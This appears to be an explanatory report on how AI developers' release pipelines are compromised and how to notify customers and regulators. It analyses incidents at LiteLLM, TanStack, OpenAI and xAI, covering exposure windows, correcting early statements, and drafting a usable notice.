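# Reporting compromises of AI release pipelines to customers and regulators

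## What a release pipeline is and how one is compromised

A release pipeline is the chain of systems that builds, tests, signs and publishes software or a trained AI model, so that customers can install it or use it over the internet. Most developers automate nearly all of it. After a programmer approves a change, the new version reaches customers' machines, often without the customers deciding to install it.

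A pipeline is compromised when someone accesses or changes it without authorisation, whether or not any harm follows. In *Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024), the US standards institute NIST gives two reasons why attackers target automated ("CI/CD") pipelines. Attackers can enter well-guarded organisations through a channel those organisations already trust, and a single break-in can quickly do widespread damage. After a compromise, the developer has to work out what happened and tell the people affected, usually before all the facts are known.

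### From source code to the customer's machine

Work starts in a source repository, a shared store that records each change to the code. An intruder who can write to it can add code that every later stage will process as if the developer had written it. This happened to the programming language PHP when an attacker broke into the project's own repository server and inserted two malicious changes. The specification of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard for protecting software on its way to users, lists the case in a table of known attacks. Attackers can also get in through programmers' own computers, which hold source code, logins and sometimes signing keys. NIST advises keeping these computers out of the build process altogether.

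An automated build system then fetches the source code, adds components from other suppliers and produces the finished product. An intruder at this stage wants to control that product. In the best-known case, the SolarWinds attack of 2020, attackers planted a program in the company's build system that inserted malicious code during each build, so reviewing the source code would not have revealed it.

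The next steps are automated tests and security scans. They are easy to overlook because they produce nothing that customers receive, but they may run on the same machines as the rest of the pipeline, with access to the same secrets. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway through which applications call many companies' language models. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains that all the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, that the publishing credentials were stored there as fixed values, and that the pipeline did not hold its security scanner, Trivy, to a known version. They believe an altered Trivy ran during a scan and gave the attackers those credentials.

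Once the product passes its tests, the developer signs it with a signing key, a secret that marks a release as the developer's own. Anyone can check the signature, but only someone with the key can create it. According to PyPI, the main public store of Python software, the signature ties the release to an identity and to a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the release's exact contents. For desktop apps, a code-signing certificate ties the key to the developer's name, and the operating system checks the certificate. Many pipelines also issue a provenance record, a signed statement of which source and which build process produced the release. Anyone who steals a long-lived signing key can write a program anywhere and pass it off as the developer's until the developer cancels the key.

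Publication means uploading the release to an app store, a download site or a package registry. A package registry is a public store, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, from which developers' machines fetch components. An intruder who steals a publishing credential can skip the earlier stages. At Codecov, another case in SLSA's table, an attacker used leaked credentials to put a malicious file where users downloaded the product. PyPI now offers Trusted Publishing, which gives a named workflow a token that expires within 15 minutes, so there is no permanent password to steal. But PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that a weakness in the workflow can be as bad as a stolen credential.

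In the last step, the customer's machine installs the release and runs it. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit. It collected stored credentials and tried to request new ones from cloud services. Many people who install such a package build software themselves, so the stolen credentials may let the attacker compromise their release pipelines too.

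The remedy for stolen secrets is credential rotation, which means replacing the passwords, keys and tokens that may have been stolen and cancelling the old ones. Rotation fails when the old ones stay valid. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a leaked key nobody had revoked led to LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026. In the Microsoft case, the security firm StepSecurity cautioned that replacing stored secrets does not cancel identity tokens that cloud services have already issued. The attacker also uploaded the second bad version after PyPI had quarantined the first, so the takedown had not ended the attacker's access. A notice that announces only a takedown can therefore reassure customers too early.

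### What a valid signature proves

Suppose a small company, Larkfield, sells a library that transcribes speech. An intruder takes control of its build machine and has it add an extra file to version 3.2. The pipeline then computes the digest of the package, including the extra file, signs that digest as Larkfield, attaches a provenance record naming Larkfield's repository and workflow, and publishes the result. A customer checks that the digest matches, that the signature is Larkfield's and that the record names the right repository. All of this is true, so every check passes and the customer installs the package with the extra file.

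The same checks would have caught a cruder attack. If the intruder had tampered with the package on a download server after Larkfield signed it, the digest would not have matched. If the intruder had uploaded it from another computer with a stolen password, the provenance record would have been missing or would have listed the wrong workflow. But an intruder inside the pipeline has access to Larkfield's identity while the package is being built, and a signature is evidence only that the signer had that access. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* makes this point about signed statements in general.

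On 11 May 2026, attackers got hostile code into the publishing workflow of TanStack, a maker of JavaScript libraries, and released 84 malicious files across 42 packages, all with valid provenance records. SLSA (2026) disputes reports that the records met Build Level 3, the highest level in its scheme for builds. It says Level 3 requires a platform to isolate builds from one another and keep signing secrets out of their reach, and that TanStack's platform did neither. SLSA has a standard to defend, but its technical point looks right. It also concedes the more important point that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted workflow, no rule applied to the resulting record will expose it.

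Other checks could have exposed the compromise. Both automated runs that published the malicious files ended with an error, so an alert on releases from failed runs would have caught them within minutes. If the build was exactly repeatable, an independent party rebuilding the packages from the same source would have got files that differed from the published ones.

While a release pipeline may be compromised, a developer cannot offer a valid signature as proof that a release is clean, and telling customers to check the signature does not help them. Customers need to know which versions are bad and, ideally, the digests of those known to be good. LiteLLM was in this position in October 2026, when its own pipeline, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" a malicious version.

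### What an AI developer ships

AI developers run the same kind of pipeline and put more through it. Joint guidance from national cyber agencies, which New Zealand's NCSC published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), divides the AI supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and third-party services.

The most distinctive item in an AI release pipeline is the model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Some developers let customers download the weights, while others keep them on their own servers. Reviewers can't read weights line by line as they read code, so an alteration is much harder to recognise. Safety filters screen requests to the model and its answers. An intruder might want only to weaken one of these filters, which would not cause a crash, and most users would notice no difference.

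The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any conversation. It is a few pages of text at most, but changing it changes the product for everyone at once. In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly refused to use sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). Users had spotted the new line because xAI let them read the prompt. Three months later, someone bypassed xAI's review process and changed the prompt again, as Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI then promised to publish its prompts, and every change to them, on the code-hosting site GitHub.

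Both episodes fit the definition of a compromise because someone made an unauthorised change to what users received, even though neither looks like a break-in from outside and the employee in February apparently meant to help. A developer that counts only outside attacks as compromises will have no procedure for reporting such a change.

Many customers send requests to a hosted service instead of installing anything. The developer can repair a hosted service without waiting for customers to act. In 2026, for example, LiteLLM fixed a flaw in its login checks on its own cloud service before it published the details. But customers of a hosted service have no file or digest to check, so they can verify very little themselves and depend almost entirely on what the developer tells them.

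The last part of the pipeline is the client libraries, desktop apps and editor extensions through which people reach the model. These are ordinary software, and publicly reported attacks have concentrated on them. The campaign that hit TanStack also produced a malicious version of the Python library of Mistral, a French AI developer. The consultancy Thoughtworks reported in *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* that on 29 October 2026 malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension were available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. It put the number of users potentially affected at up to 5,000.

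### Four situations

What a developer must report depends mostly on how far the intruder got and whose system they entered through. Four situations cover most cases, though a single incident can involve several of them.

| Situation | Who needs to know, and what they can do |
|---|---|
| (a) Hostile code ran in the pipeline, but the developer shipped nothing altered | The developer's own security staff, who can clean the machines and replace every secret the code could have read |
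| (b) Signing keys or publishing credentials were open to an intruder | App platforms and registries, which can stop accepting the old keys, and customers, who can move to newly signed versions |
| (c) An altered release reached customers | Everyone who installed it, who can remove it, rebuild affected machines and rotate credentials |
| (d) Someone altered a supplier's component | Everyone who builds with that component, who can check whether they fetched the bad version and tell their own customers |

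In practice, (a) and (b) are hard to tell apart. If hostile code ran where a signing key was present, the developer can seldom prove that the key was not stolen. An altered version of the Axios library ran in the workflow that signs OpenAI's Mac apps. OpenAI judged that the certificate had probably not leaked but replaced it anyway (*Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise*, 2026). Treating (a) as (b) means customers have to install an update, while the opposite mistake could let an attacker distribute convincing fakes, so assuming (b) seems the right default.

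Which letter applies also depends on which company is reporting. LiteLLM's compromise in March 2026 began as (d), with an altered scanner, became (b) when the attackers obtained its publishing credentials, and ended as (c). For each company that had built LiteLLM into its own product, the same release was a new case of (d). This is one reason a single compromise produces so many notices, including some in which a company reports only that it was not affected. After the attack on Mistral's library, for example, LiteLLM told its users that it was not affected because it calls Mistral's service directly and never installs the library.

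### How the report differs from other security notices

A vulnerability advisory reports an unintentional flaw. NIST distinguishes defects from attacks by intent, and its example of a defect is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used component that let attackers into many systems. Advisories follow a standard format. LiteLLM's notice about CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in how its gateway checked access keys, listed the affected versions (1.81.16 to 1.83.6), the first fixed version (1.83.7) and a recommended version to install. Upgrading resolves the problem for the customer unless someone has already exploited the flaw.

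Upgrading removes an altered release's hostile code, but the attacker keeps any passwords the code sent out. GitLab's advisory on LiteLLM's March releases, *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), therefore tells anyone who ran them to assume that every credential within reach may have leaked, and to revoke and replace it. Vulnerability and malware notices are easy to confuse because they share databases. A notice carried by Openwall (2026) lists the same releases under a vulnerability number, PYSEC-2026-2, and a malware number, MAL-2026-2144. An administrator who sees only the vulnerability number could assume that a routine upgrade is enough.

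The timing of disclosure also differs. A developer may reasonably keep a vulnerability quiet until a fix is ready, since publishing the details can show attackers how to exploit it. LiteLLM plans to go further and distribute fixes for the most severe flaws privately before announcing them. When a release has been altered, the attacker already knows all or nearly all of what a notice would reveal, and each hour of delay leaves more customers running the malicious code.

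A personal data breach notice tells people which of their information has leaked. A pipeline compromise may require many people to act even if it involves no personal data. In *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), OpenAI reported no evidence of access to user data, but all its Mac users had to update their apps because an intruder had reached the repositories that held its signing certificates.

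Some incidents don't fit any of these forms. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug that could write customers' access keys in plain text into logs that administrators could read. This was not a compromise, because nobody had attacked anything, but upgrading would not have removed the keys already in the logs. A compromise can also lead to a data breach later, when the attacker uses a stolen credential to open a customer's database. That customer may then have to notify its own users, and it will need the original developer's report to work out when the theft could have begun.

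## Establishing what was released and when to speak

Before a developer can tell customers when a theft could have begun, its staff must work out which files were released, during which hours, and how long the intruder had access. They usually know none of this when someone outside reports that the newest version looks wrong. On the first day, they check the report, stop releases, save the logs, list everything published since the earliest suspected access, compare each item with its source, determine the exposure window, issue a first notice, and revise it as the facts change. In practice these steps overlap, and staff usually have to decide within an hour or two whether to issue that notice before anyone knows the cause.

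The October 2026 compromise of LiteLLM is a useful case because the company published its thinking as it went, including parts it later found to be wrong.

### What happened at LiteLLM

On 27 May 2026, a configuration file containing a master key was mistakenly added to one of the company's public repositories. The key gave access to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool that let AI agents propose changes to code on GitHub. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (LiteLLM, 2026), staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

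The attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The platform held an unrestricted GitHub login token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, which let the attacker change any LiteLLM repository. The same day, the attacker ran automated jobs on throwaway branches to steal similar tokens from two engineers.

The malicious release came eleven days later. The times below, all in UTC, come from LiteLLM's account, the timeline in The Hacker News, and the publication time of Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026). Docker images are container images, which are ready-to-run copies of a program bundled with everything it needs.

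| 21 October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protection on the release code and points the pipeline at a lookalike repository, Berri-AI instead of BerriAI |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Container images follow on Docker Hub and GitHub's registry |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security firm Upwind reports the attack |
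| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI has quarantined the package |
| 13:41 | The security firm Socket publishes a warning |
| 14:20 | The last bad container tags are gone from Docker Hub |

LiteLLM published the root cause on 23 October.

### Why the March hardening failed

LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after the March compromise. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report, lists the measures. Releases ran through a private repository and Trusted Publishing, container tags were immutable, the pipeline signed its images, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. These are good defences against a stolen publishing password, but the October attacker did not need one. They changed where the company's own pipeline fetched its code, and the pipeline published the result under its real identity. Immutable tags stop someone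 from replacing an old version, but 1.107.0 was new, and a tag such as "latest" has to be moved to each new release to be useful.

Earlier that week LiteLLM had also relaxed the approval rule so that it could ship bug fixes faster. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release without the office laptop, and the attacker held several engineers' tokens. The relaxed rule was only part of the problem, and LiteLLM concedes that an owner's token could have switched the rule off anyway. The deeper fault was that the branch protection and the approval rule were both settings in one GitHub organisation, and a single stolen token could change them. GitHub also treats this type of token as having already passed two-factor login, so it did not ask for further proof of identity before sensitive changes.

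The normal approval process initially blocked the attacker's change to the release code, so the attacker used the owner's token to force it through. This was conspicuous and happened at least half an hour before the malicious version went out. An alert that woke someone at that point might have prevented the release.

### Receiving the report and stopping releases

According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), several security firms spotted the bad version within six minutes. LiteLLM learned of it more than an hour later, just before 6 a.m. in California. Staff then got the package frozen on PyPI in about 25 minutes. If they had responded the same way to Machluf's report at 12:06, the package would have been available for roughly 50 minutes instead of 104. So about half of the exposure on PyPI came from the delay between a correct outside report and the company acting on it.

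A developer that receives such a report can act on it immediately or verify it first. Projects get plenty of bad reports, and withdrawing a sound release breaks customers' builds. But this sort of claim is quick to verify. The attacker had left the application code alone and added three files to the installation package, so anyone who compared its file list with the previous version's would have seen them. Checking first is reasonable if someone is available to do it. If nobody is, temporarily blocking the release seems better, even at the risk of blocking a sound one.

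The container images stayed available almost an hour longer than the PyPI package because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to its Docker registry. Few people should be able to publish releases, but a developer can let more people withdraw them, including whoever is on call at night, because the worst someone can do with that permission is cause an outage.

LiteLLM also locked its public registries so that nothing further could go out. Customers may be waiting for fixes during a freeze, and LiteLLM was trying to ship more of them that week. But an attacker who still has access can publish again, as happened with Microsoft's toolkit in November. While nobody knows how the intruder got in, an urgent fix from the same pipeline could itself carry malware, so stopping releases looks clearly right. The October freeze lasted about two days. In March, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*,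 the company paused releases during a wider review and resumed with version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline.

### Saving the logs and cutting off access

By the time LiteLLM knew about the release, the attacker had destroyed part of the evidence. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that the attacker used one engineer's account to delete the workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs. A developer can't investigate properly if its only copy of the logs is on a platform the intruder controls, so it has to copy them elsewhere as the pipeline writes them. On the day it discovers a compromise, the developer should export whatever survives, such as audit logs, registry upload records and the malicious files, before it starts cleaning up.

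Keeping evidence can conflict with removing the attacker. Disabling accounts and wiping machines can erase traces and will alert the attacker. Waiting lets the attacker continue, and in this case the attacker was also searching other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI model providers. LiteLLM removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of. That must have stopped most work, but it was probably the right decision once customers were at risk. Exporting logs takes minutes, so a developer can usually do that first.

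A deleted record is also a clue, because hardly anyone has an honest reason to erase the record of a production release 14 minutes after it went out. The attacker had already deleted two runs on 10 October, within minutes of stealing the engineers' tokens. An alert on such deletions could have exposed the intrusion eleven days before any customer received malware. "We found no evidence of access" means very little if the attacker erased the relevant logs, so a notice that uses the phrase should specify which logs staff examined and which dates they cover.

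The missed revocation in May was a failure of investigation too. Staff correctly identified the key as exposed, but then nobody was responsible for following up. Overwriting the file gave little protection, because anyone who had already copied the key could still use it. An investigation into a leaked key should end only when someone has tested that the system rejects the old key and checked whether anyone used it before it was revoked. In October LiteLLM instead assumed that the attacker had every token in the organisation. Replacing them all is slow, but a shorter list would have been hard to trust after a key was missed in May.

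### Listing and comparing what went out

How far back to look depends on when the intruder first got in, and LiteLLM had to revise that date. On 21 October the company said its pipeline had been compromised that morning. Two days later it had traced the attacker's access to 10 October. The key had been exposed since 27 May, and the claim that nobody used it before October is only as reliable as the platform's logs.

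The amount of checking depends on how far back it goes. LiteLLM was on version 1.91 in early July and reached 1.107 on 21 October, so checking back to May means going through more than 16 series of releases, far more than checking back to 10 October. It seems sensible to start with the period of known access and then work backwards, provided the notice states how far the check has got. In March, Dholakia and Jaff reported that staff had checked the last 20 versions by hand and that an outside firm, Veria Labs, had reviewed them independently, so customers could see what the assurance was based on.

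The October incident post, listed on LiteLLM's blog, says more broadly that "All previous versions are safe." The company was already saying this on 22 October, when it still had the wrong explanation of how the attacker got in. Its later account describes only one malicious release, so the statement may well be true. But for eleven days the attacker could have altered any repository, and a customer running a version from that period would reasonably want to know whether someone had compared it with its source.

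The comparison has to use the published files. LiteLLM's source code for 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, and Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis*, a French account, points out that auditing only the source repository would have missed the attack. Staff need to download each package and image as a customer would and look for anything that the source doesn't explain. They should also check the source listed in the build records. Socket's researchers found that the records for the container image listed the lookalike repository, Berri-AI. Checking for an exact match on the repository name would have exposed the substitution, which the valid signature did not.

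### The exposure window and how many people it reached

LiteLLM needed to report a separate exposure window for each channel. The bad package was on PyPI for 104 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23. GitHub's registry served the bad images for about 125 minutes, until 13:51, and Docker Hub served them for 154, until 14:20. A notice that gave only the PyPI window would have falsely reassured someone who pulled the image from Docker Hub at 14:00. Where sources disagree about a time, the wider window is safer. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, as saying the package was quarantined at 13:20. That is compatible with LiteLLM's wording, "by" 13:23, and using the later time adds at most a few unnecessary checks.

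Customers who use a moving tag such as "latest" can't tell from their configuration file which image ran that morning. They have to look up the image's digest in their launch history and compare it with the digests that LiteLLM published.

Journalists and regulators will ask how many people were affected, and a rough figure is easy to produce. Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, and a week has 10,080 minutes:

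23,000,000 × 104 ÷ 10,080 ≈ 237,000 downloads

This assumes that downloads arrive at a steady rate and that each one fetches the newest version. The second assumption is wrong because many projects pin their dependencies, meaning they name an exact version and keep fetching it even after newer ones come out. Using download records from the public ClickPy dataset, Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package, roughly a fifth of the estimate. The time of day may also have lowered the count, since most of the Americas was asleep or just waking up.

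Neither number is a count of victims. Automated build systems often download a package again on every run, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads. Security scanners and mirrors (servers that keep their own copies of a registry's packages) download files without running them. The numbers can also be too low. A company's internal mirror may fetch the package once, pass it to many machines and keep serving it after PyPI's quarantine. PyPI's figures also leave out people who received the malware through the container images.

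For the same reasons, 237,000 is not a firm upper limit on the number of machines reached. Downloads could also exceed it, because a new release can set off a burst of automatic updates. In the first hours, the estimate helps a developer judge whether a problem concerns hundreds of customers or many thousands. Once real counts exist, the developer should publish them and explain what they leave out. People can check a claim such as "about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, not counting container images."

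Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, wrote that the attack was believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, a figure that probably counts each download as a person. He also reported on 26 October that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Five days is a short time to find a breach, let alone announce one, so the lack of confirmations is weak evidence of how many organisations were breached.

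### Speaking before the cause is known

Some reasons for waiting are good. Early explanations are often wrong, and people remember them. A notice may warn an attacker who is still inside. If the attacker came in through a flaw that other organisations share, disclosing it could also help other attackers exploit it, and LiteLLM (2026) argues in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that AI agents make this danger more immediate. The company had reason to worry about this on 21 October, when it suspected that the attacker had come in through a recently patched flaw.

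But these are mostly reasons to delay the explanation, and much weaker reasons to delay saying that version 1.107.0 is malicious. Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials after about four and a half hours. Martin counts from the upload, which puts the first tests shortly after 16:00 UTC. Help Net Security counts from when the data left victims' systems, which would put them somewhat later. LiteLLM published the root cause about 57 hours after the upload. Customers who heard nothing until then would have been replacing their credentials two days after the attacker began testing them.

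Silence wouldn't have kept the incident secret, because Socket published its warning at 13:41, and Docker Hub kept serving the bad image for another 39 minutes. If the developer says nothing, customers learn about the incident from outsiders, who know less about which of the developer's channels are affected.

A first notice needs to give the bad versions, the channels that distributed them, the hours they were available, the last good version and what to do now. Staff can establish all of this without knowing how the intruder got in, but they do need to know what the malware does. LiteLLM's malware ran every time Python started, so using Python's own installer, pip, to inspect or remove the package would set it off again. The company told users to delete the files by other means first, advice that came from examining the malicious package. It makes sense to have different people examine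 the malware and trace the attacker, so that the notice doesn't have to wait for the slower job.

The developer should try to lock its accounts and registries before it publishes the notice, since this removes most of the risk that comes with alerting the attacker. If one channel will take another hour to close, as Docker Hub did, the developer shouldn't delay the notice, because people are still downloading the malware from that channel. Staff should also record when they first learned of the problem, because legal deadlines may run from that moment.

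If the evidence is still thin, the notice can make that clear. LiteLLM did this in March, when it titled its post a "suspected" incident and wrote that a maintainer's PyPI account "may" have been compromised. A false alarm still takes up a few hours of customers' time, but when a package steals credentials, that usually does less harm than a late warning.

### Correcting what was said

Several of LiteLLM's early statements didn't survive the investigation.

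| Early statement | Later account |
|---|---|
| The pipeline was compromised at "4:00 AM PST" on 21 October | The release went out at about 4:40 AM Pacific daylight time, and the attacker had been inside since 10 October |
| The attacker took GitHub tokens from the logs of an internal LiteLLM deployment | The attacker took the owner's token from the Agent Platform and the engineers' tokens through automated jobs |
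| The way in was probably a recently patched flaw | The way in was the master key leaked in May |
| The attacker had to beat "multiple independent security controls" | The owner's token could switch off the approval rule and had overridden the protection on the release code |

The company made a small mistake by writing "4:00 AM PST" when California was on daylight time. Taken literally, that means 12:00 UTC, 20 minutes after the malware appeared on PyPI. Someone who installed it at 11:50 UTC could have wrongly concluded they were safe if the company hadn't also given the exact windows in UTC. A notice for customers around the world should use UTC throughout.

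LiteLLM said that it suspected the patched flaw but hadn't confirmed it, so correcting the statement did little damage. The line about independent controls was flattering and stated without qualification, and Martin was still quoting it on 26 October, three days after the company had published a fuller account. Early statements about how well defended a company was have a high risk of being wrong, and customers can't act on them.

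LiteLLM had seen cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, put a user's GitHub token into the text of a response, which a gateway might then store in its logs. The attacker turned out to have obtained the tokens another way, but anyone who logs responses should still check their logs for tokens.

On 23 October LiteLLM published its root-cause account, calling it the "canonical source of truth". It left the earlier incident post online and added a dated note that some of its assumptions had proved inaccurate or incomplete, with a link to the new account. This is better than deleting or quietly rewriting the old post, because customers who acted on it can see what they relied on, and so can investigators. However, people still find and quote the old text, as Martin did. LiteLLM also didn't identify in the note which assumptions were wrong, so readers had to compare two long posts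 to find out. A short table like the one above would have solved that.

The company did change at least one line of the post. Help Net Security quoted the opening with "4:00 AM PST", and it now reads "In the early morning". None of the dated updates at the top of the post mentions the edit. The edit removed an error and probably misled nobody, but it doesn't fit with LiteLLM's statement that it had left the text in its original form, and LiteLLM could have fixed this by adding a dated update about the change.

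LiteLLM used the word "contained" in the post's title and should have defined it. On 23 October the company was still revoking tokens across its internal systems and suppliers. The word was fair if it meant that the attacker could no longer publish releases, but a customer could easily have taken it to mean that the attacker had lost all access.

Revisions continued for weeks. LiteLLM replaced the key that signs its container images on 23 October, but it did not add the new key's fingerprint, a short code for checking that a key is the right one, until 30 October, when it also reported that GitHub now showed the change as verified. Until then, customers apparently had to accept the new key on weak proof, just after an attacker had used an engineer's stolen token to approve a release. On 15 November the company announced that it had stopped using a stored signing key. That leaves one less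 secret to steal, but it wouldn't have stopped the October release, which the company's own pipeline signed.

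## Telling customers

Customers open a compromise notice to find out whether it concerns them and what they should do in the next hour. A usable notice gives the exact versions with their digests, the exposure window in UTC, whom it affects and whom it doesn't, how to check, what to do first, what the developer still doesn't know, and when the next update will come. Larkfield, the invented transcription company whose build machine added a file to version 3.2, could publish something like this:

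> Do not use version 3.2 of the Larkfield Python library. It contains malicious code that steals passwords and keys. It was available on PyPI on 4 June from 09:10 to 11:25 UTC, and the full digests of both files are at the end of this post. You are affected if any computer, build system or container image of yours installed 3.2, directly or through another package. Customers who only use our website do not need to do anything. We compared versions 3.1.0 to 3.1.4 with our source code and found no differences, but we have not yet checked older versions. Search your lock files, build logs and package mirrors for larkfield 3.2. Do not start Python on a computer that has it. Disconnect that computer from the network, then use a different computer to replace every password and key the affected one could read. We do not know how the intruder got in, or whether they can still publish under our name.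 Please do not install any new Larkfield version until we confirm here that it is safe. We will post the next update on 4 June at 15:00 UTC, whether or not we have news.

(A lock file records the exact version of every package that a project uses.) The last paragraph changes what customers do, because if the intruder may still be able to publish, they should refuse any update, including one that looks like the fix. The fixed time for the next post also stops Larkfield from waiting for a complete account before it posts again.

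### LiteLLM's notice of March 2026

LiteLLM posted its notice about the malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on 24 March, the day the attacker published them, and added to it until 30 March. The notice contains most of what a customer needs, but it has several faults that are easy to miss and could have led someone to think they were safe.

LiteLLM's notice lists dated updates below its title, newest first. This format is good because a reader returning on 27 March could see that the company had added a second malicious network address the day before, and search their logs again. However, the line above the updates still gave 27 March as the latest revision after the company had added an entry for 30 March.

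LiteLLM gives the exact version numbers of the two bad releases but no digests for them. It explains that 1.82.7 carried malicious code in one file of the gateway and that 1.82.8 also had a file called litellm_init.pth. It doesn't explain that Python reads files ending in .pth every time it starts, so 1.82.8 could steal credentials on a machine where nobody used LiteLLM.

The notice gives three different time windows. According to its summary, the packages were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but the list of affected users covers 10:39 to 16:00, and the scripts for checking build logs cover 08:00 to 12:44. Three days later, Dholakia and Jaff explained that PyPI had quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes and that LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted them by 16:00, which accounts for part of the discrepancy. The wider window is safer for customers, but the notice needed a sentence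 explaining the difference.

Two lists of conditions follow. Readers "may be affected if any" on the first list hold, and are "not affected if any" on the second do. Many companies meet conditions on both. A firm that uses LiteLLM's cloud service is on the "not affected" list even if one of its engineers installed 1.82.8 on a laptop that morning. LiteLLM handled this better in its May notice about Mistral's library, where it told anyone who had separately installed that package to follow Mistral's instructions.

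The first check in the March notice is the command `pip show litellm`, which runs the startup file in 1.82.8. LiteLLM's October notice avoided this problem. The command adds little harm where Python has already run, but on a freshly built machine it could trigger the theft. Another check looks for litellm_init.pth only in the system-wide folder for Python 3.13. Many projects keep their packages elsewhere, and 1.82.7 never had the file, so an empty result is weak evidence that a machine is safe.

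On 25 March LiteLLM updated its notice with two scripts from a user that search GitHub and GitLab build logs for the bad versions. By default the scripts search the current day, which was already the wrong day, though LiteLLM tells people to change the dates. It doesn't warn them that the search pattern matches "litellm-1.82.7" but misses "litellm==1.82.7", the form that LiteLLM uses in its own summary and that some installers print in their logs.

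LiteLLM's list of urgent actions starts with replacing all secrets, followed by looking for the malicious file. Anyone who follows that order on the infected machine may expose the new secrets to the attacker too. Speed matters, but disconnecting a machine takes only a minute, so it is better to do that first and then replace the secrets from a different machine. LiteLLM also tells users to remove the file "immediately" and mentions preserving evidence only afterwards.

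The most useful part arrived on 27 March, when LiteLLM published tables of versions it had checked. For each one, staff downloaded the published file, computed its digest, searched it for known traces of the malware and compared its contents with the matching change in the source repository. The first row looks like this, with "IOCs" standing for indicators of compromise:

| Version | SHA-256 | Clean of IOCs | Matches Git | Git commit | Status |
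|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.82.6 | 164a3ef3e19f309e… | Yes | Yes | 38d477507dad | Clean |

The "Matches Git" column in LiteLLM's tables is the most useful, because comparing a release with its source shows any unexplained change, while a search for known traces can find only malware that somebody has already described. LiteLLM says it checked every release from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 on both PyPI and Docker. The Docker table goes back to 1.78.0, but the PyPI table stops at 1.81.3, so someone running 1.80 from PyPI has only that general assurance. The tables also show only the first 16 of each digest's 64 characters, which is enough for a person to compare by eye but not for a program that enforces digests.

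The tables also show that a version number isn't enough to identify a release's source code. Version 1.81.15 on PyPI came from a different commit than version 1.81.15 on Docker.

LiteLLM warned that details might change but never gave a time for the next update. It directed people to its X account for news.

### Exposed keys without an altered release

OpenAI published two notices in the spring of 2026 about a different problem. Malicious code had been in a position to access its signing keys, but the company found no altered release, so customers had nothing to remove. Mac users had to install newly signed apps before OpenAI revoked the old certificate, and watch for fake apps until then.

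| | Axios notice | TanStack notice |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the attack | 31 March | 11 May |
| Where the hostile code ran | The workflow that signs OpenAI's Mac apps | Two employees' computers |
| What it could reach | The Mac signing certificate | Repositories holding signing certificates for several platforms |
| What OpenAI thinks the attacker got | Probably not the certificate | "Limited credential material" |
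| Date of the notice | 10 April | 13 May |
| Date for revoking the old Mac certificate | 8 May | 12 June |

OpenAI announced the Axios incident after ten days, on a Friday night, according to Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) (the news outlet has no connection with the library). The delay did less harm than it would have if a release had been altered, because no customer's machine was running hostile code. It also gave OpenAI time to prepare newly signed apps for customers to install when they read the notice. But a fake app would have been most convincing during those ten days, when nobody knew to be suspicious. That risk depended largely on when Apple started refusing the old certificate, and OpenAI gives no date.

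The company delayed revoking its exposed certificate because macOS might then have blocked new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's genuine older apps. In the meantime, it relied on Apple's notarization, a scan that apps must pass to run on macOS by default. OpenAI had stopped new notarizations under the old certificate, so a fake signed with it would run only if the user overrode the block. OpenAI gave users about a month to update and promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

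That left a limited risk that an attacker could still put OpenAI's genuine signature on a malicious app and persuade someone to click past the warning. A month seems reasonable in April, when OpenAI thought the certificate had probably not leaked. The case for it is weaker in May, because the attacker had definitely taken credentials from the affected repositories. OpenAI doesn't specify whether those included certificates, but it repeated its explanation almost word for word and allowed 30 days instead of 28.

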